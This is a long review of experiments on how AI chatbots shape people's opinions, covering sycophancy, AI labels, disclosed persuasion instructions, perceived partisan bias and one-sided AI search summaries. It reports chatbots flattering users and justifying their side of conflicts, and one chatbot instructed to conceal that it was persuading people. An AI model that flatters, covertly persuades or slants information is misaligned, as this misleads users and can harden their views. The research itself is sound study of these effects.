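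Most researchers would not have predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, recruited through professional mailing lists. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82% expected it to push people's choices further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would draw choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. The 110 who also made predictions for individual tasks expected a small effect, an average increase of 0.08 standard deviations. Still, the experts' answers make it hard to argue that the researchers picked tasks in which everyone knew flattery was harmless.

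### Comparing the results

Here are the main results from the three studies. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | Outcome | AI used | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of political opinion | Told to agree | Chat about cats and dogs | +2.68 points |
| Rathje and colleagues | Certainty of political opinion | Told to agree | Chat about cats and dogs | +4.04 points |
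| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of political opinion | Told to disagree | Chat about cats and dogs | −2.28 points |
| Rathje and colleagues | Extremity of political opinion | Default assistant | Chat about cats and dogs | No significant increase |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right in a real conflict | Told to justify the user | AI told to condemn the user | +1.03 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a real conflict | Told to justify the user | AI told to condemn the user | −0.49 points |
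| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between people with opposite leanings | No instruction to agree | No chat | −0.22 SD |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap between people with opposite leanings | Told to support the leaning | No chat | −0.03 SD, not significant |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The same gap, in confidence | Told to support the leaning | No chat | +0.12 SD |

Two studies tested chatbots with no instruction to agree or disagree, and neither found that they hardened views on average. Political opinions did not become significantly more extreme, and decisions moved closer together. In the table, views hardened only when researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues' results may still be relevant to default assistants, because the commercial models they tested endorsed people's behaviour about as often as their justifying chatbot did.

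In the last two rows, the same chatbot changed people's confidence but not their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence by asking people how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a threshold, for example that they should give more than half their money. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people were more confident in the side they had first favoured. This is consistent with their choices staying the same, because someone can become surer that giving little is right and still give the same amount. Rathje and colleagues also found that a chatbot told to agree makes people more certain. The claim that extra sycophancy doesn't polarise people therefore applies to their choices, not their confidence.

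That claim also rests on an average of two models that responded differently to the instruction. When Conlon and Schwardmann told GPT-4o to be more sycophantic, it still reduced the gap between choices by 0.09 standard deviations. The newer GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, widened the gap by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), so the instruction may affect some models more than others.

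### Why a biased adviser can still change minds

Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in a chatbot's advice outweighs its flattery. A person who favours an option has usually thought of more reasons for it than against it, so the chatbot's opposing arguments are more likely to be new to them than its supporting ones.

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that an option is right, which is odds of 7 to 3. A chatbot gives her five arguments for it and three against. She has already considered four of the supporting arguments and one of the opposing ones, so those don't change her confidence. That leaves one new argument for the option and two against. If each new argument multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, her confidence falls to 61%, even though the chatbot gave her more arguments for the option than against it.

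A more sycophantic chatbot might give her six arguments in favour and two against, with one new to her on each side. The two new arguments cancel out, and she stays at 70%. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's first chatbot, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% from the more sycophantic version. The same reasoning could explain why the default assistant had no detectable effect on opinions about gun control, since many people have already heard the arguments on both sides.

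Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other reasons why information might influence people more than validation does. A little validation can make people more willing to listen to an objection, and people may discount praise from a chatbot that praises everyone, much as an employer discounts a transcript when every student gets top marks.

In the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the first chatbot. This is the best evidence that the chatbot informed people, and it makes it unlikely that the chatbot narrowed the gap just by making choices more random. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, since the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide.

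The content of the advice also seemed to matter more than its tone. The share of arguments on the user's side was the best predictor of how far choices moved together, and flattery was the worst. This held even among conversations with the same version of the chatbot. However, the researchers didn't control which arguments came up in each conversation. Someone already wavering might have asked more questions and so heard more objections.

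Conlon and Schwardmann's other evidence is weaker. People became more certain that their final choice was the best one, and the researchers take this as a sign that the conversation was informative to them. But in the 23 tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more, by 0.19 standard deviations compared with 0.12. That chatbot gave people fewer reasons to reconsider, so validation is at least as plausible an explanation for the extra certainty.

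The chatbot may also have made people's choices more similar by recommending compromises. In the shared-fund conversation, it suggested giving between 40% and 50%. In another, it suggested that someone who preferred savings could put 20% of their money into shares, and they did. Advice to choose a middle option would narrow the gap between two groups even if it taught them nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann don't rule out this explanation. It can't easily explain the improved accuracy, but it could account for part of the effect in tasks with no right answer.

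A study of spoken conversations also found little connection between a chatbot's manner and its influence. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group recorded their own views. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to hold one of the two positions, gave others no position, and told none of them to persuade anyone.

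The chatbot assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinion 0.96 points in that direction, compared with the group that made recordings. The chatbot assigned the opposite position moved opinion 0.38 points the other way. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough". People who initially disagreed with that view moved further, so the conversations narrowed the differences between participants by about a tenth. But they moved towards the model's own apparent leaning rather than the middle. This differs from what Aldahoul and colleagues found for uninstructed models, but it concerns only one topic and one model.

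Frantzi and colleagues used another model to classify the transcripts, and it labeled 98% of the conversations with the chatbot that had no position as sycophantic. Across all the chatbots, sycophancy was associated with more pleasant conversations but had no detectable association with how far people's opinions moved. Their definition of sycophancy includes softened disagreement as well as agreement, so a chatbot that praised someone's insight but told them they were overlooking something could count as sycophantic.

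The chatbots did differ in substance. The one arguing that feminism had not gone far enough introduced evidence in 98% of its conversations and addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The one arguing the opposite addressed the reasons of 25% of the people who disagreed with it, and changed the subject more often. These differences match the sizes of the two effects, as the information account would predict. The study is a poor test of sycophancy because few conversations were free of it. The estimated effect of sycophancy is compatible with a shift of about half a point in either direction, which is more than the effect of the chatbot with no position.

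### When the AI hears only one side

The information account depends on the chatbot having something to add, and in a quarrel it often has very little. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister left him out of a family dinner, but doesn't mention that he insulted her husband at the last one. The chatbot can't learn this from general knowledge about families. It can suggest how his sister might see things or ask what he has left out, but if it does neither, he gets approval without any new information to outweigh it.

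According to Iyer, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Leaving out the other side of a quarrel is like leaving out the opposing arguments in one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. If their account is right, a default assistant should do less to moderate people's views of their own conflicts than it did in the experiment, and might harden those views.

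The evidence is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. Cheng and colleagues found a large gap between people who talked to the justifying chatbot and those who talked to the condemning one, but we don't know how much of it the justifying chatbot caused. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiment, the agreeable chatbot accounted for slightly more than half of the gap between the two instructed versions. If the same were true of the real conflicts, agreement would have made people feel more in the right by a little over half a point. That is only a guess, because politics and family disputes may work differently.

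The effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right was also smaller in real conflicts than in imagined ones. People in a real dispute have much more information about it than the chatbot has, so they may give its assessment less weight. People imagining a stranger's dispute have only a short description and the reply. The experiments differed in other ways too. For example, people with real conflicts chatted for eight rounds instead of reading a single reply.

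Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks raised moral questions, such as how much to share with a stranger. In these tasks, the first chatbot reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, about half as much as in the other tasks. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot drew people together on moral questions at all, or whether it had less effect on them than on other decisions. Even these tasks differ from a quarrel, because the chatbot could know all the rules and the participants had no history with the strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

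Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial did involve personal matters, and it found no significant difference in certainty between people who used a sycophantic chatbot and those who used a neutral one. But participants could discuss any personal matter, and a neutral chatbot may help someone choose a career yet do little to show them their sister's side of an argument.

### Talking to another person afterwards

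People who say they are willing to apologise may behave differently when they talk to someone. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed how people behaved in a conversation after using a chatbot. First, 83 students discussed with the chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot ran the much older GPT-3.5 and supported the student's view, opposed it, or gave arguments on both sides. Each student then discussed the same question by text with a person who was secretly a member of the research team. This person followed a script that began with disagreement and gradually moved towards consensus.

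After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of students changed their stance, compared with 31% after the balanced one and 33% after the supportive one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The paper's text and summary table conflict on whether the difference between the opposing and supportive chatbots was also significant, but the counts give a p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

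A third of the students changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Agreement alone probably didn't persuade them. Many probably had no firm opinion to begin with, and Song and colleagues counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change. Since the study had no group without a chatbot, the 59% figure shouldn't be read as the share of people persuaded by disagreement.

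In the conversation that followed, students who had used the supportive chatbot expressed agreement with the other person in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was similar in all three groups, at 11% to 14%, so the supportive chatbot did not make students more combative. Students may have picked up the manner of the chatbot they had just used. The researchers appear to have treated 502 exchanges as separate pieces of evidence, although they came from only 83 people, so the differences are less certain than the statistical test suggests.

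This seems to conflict with the finding that agreeable advice makes people less willing to repair a relationship, but an agreeable chatbot could make someone both politer in an abstract debate and more stubborn in their own quarrels. It is easy to tell a stranger "you make a good point" about environmental policy, whereas apologising to a sister means admitting fault.

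## What happens when people distrust the AI or trust someone else

Suppose a man who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves asks a chatbot about it, and it disagrees. He might ignore the answer because he thinks chatbots are unreliable or that this one is biased against his party. Or he might think well of the chatbot but trust a politician who says the opposite. Researchers have tested what happens when people distrust AI in general and when they suspect it of a particular motive. They have hardly studied what happens when someone people trust contradicts the AI.

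Someone who distrusts a chatbot can still check its figures and follow its reasoning, so its arguments can still be useful. Distrust should therefore matter more when people take a chatbot's word for something than when it gives them reasons they can judge for themselves.

### Distrust of AI in general

People who trust AI less change their minds less, but they do change them. David Rand, who worked on the original conspiracy experiments, said this in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). He also described an unpublished experiment in which GPT-4 explained structural racism to Republicans. He said it worked "pretty much as well" as the chatbot in the conspiracy experiments, although many people accuse AI of being "woke". These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distrust, because people who distrust AI may also be harder to persuade for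 other reasons.

Experiments that randomly assign a label avoid this problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group. It rose by 13.1 points in a second group, which saw the European Union's official badge for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and the results ruled out a larger difference.

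The label gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing a label. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. This experiment suggests the rule will do little to make chatbots less persuasive.

AI labels seem to reduce belief more when they are on pictures than when they are on text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that labels on written messages made no difference to how persuasive they were. This may be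 because a photograph no longer seems to prove that something happened once people know AI generated it, while the strength of an argument about rent control doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### The same chatbot with a human label

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. The results didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and making the chatbot sound more human didn't matter either.

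Not everyone believed the label. In the expert group, 45% later wrote something showing they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. The result stayed the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Boissin as warning that the source could still matter in other settings.

Who people thought they were talking to seemed to matter in *Artificial Influence?*, a study led by Natasha Goel. Its 1,690 American participants each held a false or unsupported belief and discussed it with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. They were told they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey taker who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. GPT-4o was most persuasive when labeled an expert, and significantly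 more so than when labeled a survey taker. The ChatGPT label had no significant advantage over the survey taker label, but this doesn't establish that the expert and ChatGPT labels differed significantly from each other. How objective or knowledgeable participants thought AI was made no detectable difference.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because people don't lose face by giving way to a machine. Their 554 British and American participants had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. All of them debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, but only some were told it was an AI. The others thought they were talking to a communication student,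 a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with a human one.

Participants rated the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because it hadn't convinced them.

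Ballot and colleagues think their result differs from Boissin's because health is more personal and because attitudes to AI have become more negative. The difference could also arise because they removed 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. If all 87 had kept their beliefs unchanged, the average fall in belief with a human label would have been about 9 points, much closer to the 7-point fall with the AI.

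*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human sources did not differ in their effect on attitudes, but that AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do.

The "experts" in these recent experiments were all chatbots, so the results show the effect of the expert label, not how well a real expert would argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested real people and found that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters. A human expert who argues by text may therefore gain some persuasiveness from a trusted title but lose more by producing fewer facts. However, debaters are experts in arguing, and a vaccine specialist might be more persuasive than a debater about vaccines.

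### Revealing the instruction to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions. People in this group read which position the chatbot would argue for, that it would use facts and expert opinions, and that it had been instructed not to admit it was trying to persuade them. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Disclosing the instructions reduced the estimated persuasion on all 60 issues, and the reduction didn't detectably depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

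People who saw the instructions looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative than the control group did. But they weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it, so a campaign that is open about its chatbot could damage its own reputation.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Costello and colleagues warned believers that a chatbot would try to change their minds, and the warning had no detectable effect on how much their belief fell. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the fall. Belief fell by about 11 points without the warning, and the warning could have made that fall anywhere from 6 points smaller to 2.5 points larger.

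There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect from the conspiracy warning. Someone who has just explained why they think the moon landing was faked can easily tell that the chatbot is arguing against them. The British card revealed something less obvious, that the chatbot was hiding its purpose. Because the card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its concealment together, the experiment can't show which of them made people resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive, although the disclosure also worked on the half of those issues on which persuasion was weaker.

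### Telling people the chatbot is against their party

Donald Trump and Elon Musk have both called AI "woke". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such attacks make a chatbot less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk each person out of one such belief, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

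Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT was trained on sources slanted towards the other party. Another read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a picture of him with Trump. Using only true details, the researchers could present Altman to each side as an opponent.

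A third group read only that AI systems can be biased and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The control group read nothing. These were the average changes in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| ChatGPT's sources favour the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
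| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The general warning had almost no effect. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports a difference of 0.03 points between the warned group and the control group, well within chance variation. The study is the most direct comparison of general doubt with suspicion of a particular motive, and only the suspicion made the chatbot less persuasive.

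After the stronger warning, agreement still fell by about 72% as much as in the control group, so the chatbot kept most of its influence over people who had just read that it was against their party. The warning reduced complete changes of mind slightly more. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% abandoned it after the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% in the control group.

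The surviving share may be somewhat too high, because every group had a conversation about its mistaken belief, so there was no comparison group without one. The researchers selected people who held such a belief, and some would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. If this accounted for 0.2 points of each fall, the conversation's effect would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66, a cut of 34% instead of 28%.

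To find out how people resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more. They weren't detectably more dismissive, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably. In Zaller's terms, the warning gave the chatbot the party label that its answers usually lack, and people resisted what it said instead of ignoring it.

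The warning also made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. This could matter more than the 28%, because a conversation has no effect on someone who avoids it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warnings worked better on strong partisans or on people who already distrusted AI. But the warnings appeared in a survey, and a party leader who repeated the charge for months might do more damage.

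### Which models Americans see as slanted

Many Americans see chatbots' answers to political questions as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) draws on 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

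People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Musk's company xAI had the second-strongest left-leaning slant, even though it advertises its models as unbiased. People didn't know which company's model wrote each answer, so their ratings reflect the text and not the company's reputation. They might well have rated xAI's answers differently if they had known the source. Companies have replaced most of these models since 2025.

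A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and people said they were more likely to trust and use models that gave such answers. When asked about the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model argued only for abolition, while a Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warns that neutrality has limits, because people may see a plain fact as biased. A chatbot could win their trust by presenting a settled question as open, but that would make it less useful. The experiment measured how people perceived the answers, not whether the answers changed their opinions.

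### Following moral advice without trusting the adviser

People can also follow advice from an adviser they have a low opinion of. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave British participants everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants read advice to be selfish or unselfish, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate.

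Answers differed by about 13 points out of 100 depending on which way the advice leaned. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice wasn't significantly more persuasive under his name. With only 189 participants, though, the label could have changed the advice's effect by as much as 8 points in either direction without the study detecting it.

A second study, with 490 people, is more convincing. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with other problems. Half got useful answers, and half got nonsense, such as a suggestion to hold daily interpretive dance sessions to deal with lazy colleagues. Then everyone received sensible-sounding advice, either selfish or unselfish, on a dilemma they had already answered. People who had seen the nonsense trusted AdviceAI much less but followed its advice just as much. In their group, answers after selfish and unselfish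 advice differed by about 29 points, compared with 24 in the other group, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

A third study, with 663 people, casts doubt on the idea that people judge the reasons and not the adviser, though the earlier results fit it. All of them received advice to be selfish. When the chatbot recommended selling the laptop online and only restated the dilemma, it moved people about as much as when it gave good reasons. When it gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, people moved 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

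In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a chatbot without facts lost most of its effect. The difference is probably how firmly people hold the opinion. Few have a settled view about a stranger's laptop, so a recommendation may be enough to sway them, whereas someone who believes in a conspiracy theory needs a reason to give it up. The third study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so we can't tell exactly how much of each shift the advice caused.

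### When a trusted source disagrees

None of these experiments had a chatbot contradict someone the participant trusted. There seems to be no published experiment in which a chatbot disagrees with a participant's own party leader, doctor or religious authority. Changing a chatbot's label is a poor substitute because it changes who seems to be giving the advice, but people still hear only one side.

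The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary political messages. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite two in which information about a policy remained just as persuasive when people also learned that their party took the opposite position. If the same holds for chatbots, a party leader's disagreement alone might reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness less than the suspicion that the chatbot is on the other side. Hostility seems to matter more than a party's opposing position. In another experiment they cite, information about Barack Obama's health care law shifted opinion by 6 percentage points under normal conditions, but by only 3 when the researchers first strengthened people's party identity and then presented the information rudely.

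A doctor may be a stronger rival to the chatbot than a politician, because a doctor can examine the patient and answer questions about what the chatbot said. If the doctor and the chatbot share the weight a patient gives to advice, as Yaniv's work suggests, a patient who trusts the doctor more will give the chatbot less than half of that weight. Ballot and colleagues' result hints that people prefer to hear about health from a human, but the supposed humans in their study were students, journalists and trainees, who lack a doctor's authority.

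## AI advice where people have no settled opinion or other source

On many questions, the person asking a chatbot has nobody else to consult, so no party leader or doctor contradicts its answer. Even the sceptics expect AI advice to matter in these cases.

The gap can be in what a person knows or in what anyone has published. Few Americans know anything about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, so for most of them it is an empty information space, but historians have written plenty about it and a chatbot can draw on their work. A race for county commissioner may be a data void as well, if the candidates have no websites and no newspaper covers them. However, a commissioner who has served for 20 years may have a firm, well-founded opinion of her challenger even though almost nothing has been published about him.

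Whether someone already has an opinion affects how much an AI's answer influences them, and gaps in the written record affect how good that answer is likely to be.

### Weighing advice by the evidence behind an opinion

A simple model treats an opinion as an average of the observations behind it. Suppose two residents each rate their water board at 50 out of 100. One is a newcomer who has phoned the board once, so his rating rests on one observation. The other is a retired plumber whose rating rests on 95. A chatbot rates the board at 80, and both residents treat its answer as worth five observations. Each then works out a new rating as if pooling two samples:

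new opinion = (own evidence × own opinion + advice evidence × advice) ÷ (own evidence + advice evidence)

The newcomer's rating becomes (1 × 50 + 5 × 80) ÷ 6, or 75. The plumber's becomes (95 × 50 + 5 × 80) ÷ 100, or 51.5. The newcomer moved 25 points because he gave the chatbot 83% of the weight, while the plumber gave it 5% and moved 1.5. Someone with no evidence would give it 100% and adopt its rating.

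Real people probably differ less than this. In the experiments on advice, people typically gave an adviser's opinion a weight of 20% to 40%, even on questions they knew little about. If the advice was worth five observations, they treated their own guesses as worth 7.5 to 20. People seem to overrate the evidence behind their own opinions, so few will be as easy to persuade as the newcomer.

People with firm opinions can also change their views more than the plumber did. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the average belief in a conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation with GPT-5.2. If the chatbot's position was 0, the believers gave that position a weight of about 18%. For someone with 95 observations, that would make the conversation worth about 21 observations instead of five. But it's equally possible that the believers had less evidence for their opinions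 than the plumber, and we can't tell from the formula which explanation is right.

The likely Trump voters who moved 3.9 points towards Harris are closer to the plumber. If they started at about 10 on the scale and the chatbot argued for 100, they gave its position a weight of about 4%. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to whether firm or unsettled opinions shift more, but the 17-fold gap between the two residents comes from the numbers chosen for them.

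### Little-known history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested how learning about an unfamiliar subject from AI affects people's opinions. Its 1,912 American participants read short summaries of the Seattle strike and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to write as a historian and teacher or to give the events a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

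The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summary, 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative version. The liberal version raised the average among liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative version had a significant effect only on people who were already conservative, so it amplified existing leanings more than it countered them.

Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, had thought the summaries might well have no effect. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), he said the effect probably arose because few people knew the events. He thinks the team would probably have found nothing if it had used the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, because many people already have strong opinions about those. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment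 didn't include a famous event to test it.

The evidence for the default summary's effect is also weak. The effect was barely significant across all participants and wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis by Shu and colleagues found moderate evidence of no effect in each of the three.

Even taken at face value, a shift of 0.10 on a five-point scale is 2.5 points out of 100, a tenth of the newcomer's shift. One reason it is so small is that the comparison group also read about the events, so the experiment measured the difference between GPT-4o's slant and Wikipedia's, not the full effect of reading about a strike for the first time. Another is that people who have never heard of the Seattle strike may still have firm opinions about strikes.

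### A ballot measure on psychedelics

Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a state ballot measure than on American presidential candidates. In 2024, Massachusetts voted on Question 4, a proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. About 500 people discussed the measure with a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that support among sceptics rose by almost 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, and support among proponents fell considerably when it argued against. Smithsonian magazine gives the average shift as roughly 10 to 14 points, compared with about two to four for Harris and Trump.

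A lack of opinion doesn't fully explain why the voters moved. In a poll published in mid-October, 43% of Massachusetts voters said they would vote yes and 43% said no, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Poll finds 4 of 5 ballot questions have strong support* (2024). The magazine Reason reports that 14% were undecided in two early polls and 6% in a late October poll. So at least six in seven voters leaned one way or the other, although these polls don't measure how certain they were.

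Party probably explains more of the difference. In the late October poll, 59% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans supported the measure, a much smaller gap than in a presidential race. A voter could change their mind about psychedelics without siding with the other party. The result is better evidence about opinions with weak ties to a party than about topics on which people have few other sources of information. Party can't be the whole explanation either, because opponents of candidates in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points.

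The people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American. This fits both Zaller's account and the success of Kalla and Broockman's canvassers in a primary.

### Search summaries and autocomplete

Many people now see AI advice without opening a chatbot, because search engines put an AI summary on the results page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the 12 results were about benefits, four were about harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

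The summary contained only information already in the results. Compared with the same page without a summary, a summary of the benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 on a six-point scale, and a summary of the harms lowered them by 0.40. Summaries of the harms had more effect at the top of the page than in the middle. They also changed what people said they would do, while summaries of the benefits had no significant effect on that.

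Xu and colleagues found that summaries of the benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who were less familiar with the topic. Each extra point of familiarity, on another six-point scale, cut the effect by 0.19. The effect would almost disappear for someone two points more familiar than average and roughly double for someone two points less familiar. Familiarity made no detectable difference to the effect of harm summaries. The researchers asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, so the summary itself may have changed how well informed people felt.

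AI suggestions can influence opinions on well-known issues too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone typed "In my view", for example, the tool might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Constitution. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards it. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer that AI can make mistakes did little to reduce the effect.

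This table converts the main results to a 100-point scale:

| Source | Topic | What people saw | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Little-known history | GPT-4o's default summary instead of Wikipedia's | 2.5 |
| Shu and colleagues | Little-known history | GPT-4o's liberal summary instead of Wikipedia's | 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Debated health topics | A one-sided summary of balanced search results | 7.5 to 8 |
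| Science News | The death penalty and other social issues | Biased autocomplete suggestions | About 12 |
| Smithsonian magazine | Psychedelics ballot measure | A chatbot arguing for one side | 10 to 14 |
| Smithsonian magazine | Harris and Trump | A chatbot arguing for one side | 2 to 4 |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and comparison groups, but if unfamiliarity mattered most, the history summaries should have had the largest effect and the death penalty suggestions one of the smallest. How hard the AI pushed seems to matter at least as much as unfamiliarity. The two experiments by Lin and colleagues used a similar method on different topics, and Xu and colleagues compared people who knew different amounts about the same topic. Both comparisons suggest AI has more influence where opinions are less settled, but neither team controlled how much people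 knew beforehand.

### Local races in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave many people a reason to ask a chatbot about candidates they had never heard of. Two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, according to a National Conference on Citizenship survey cited in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

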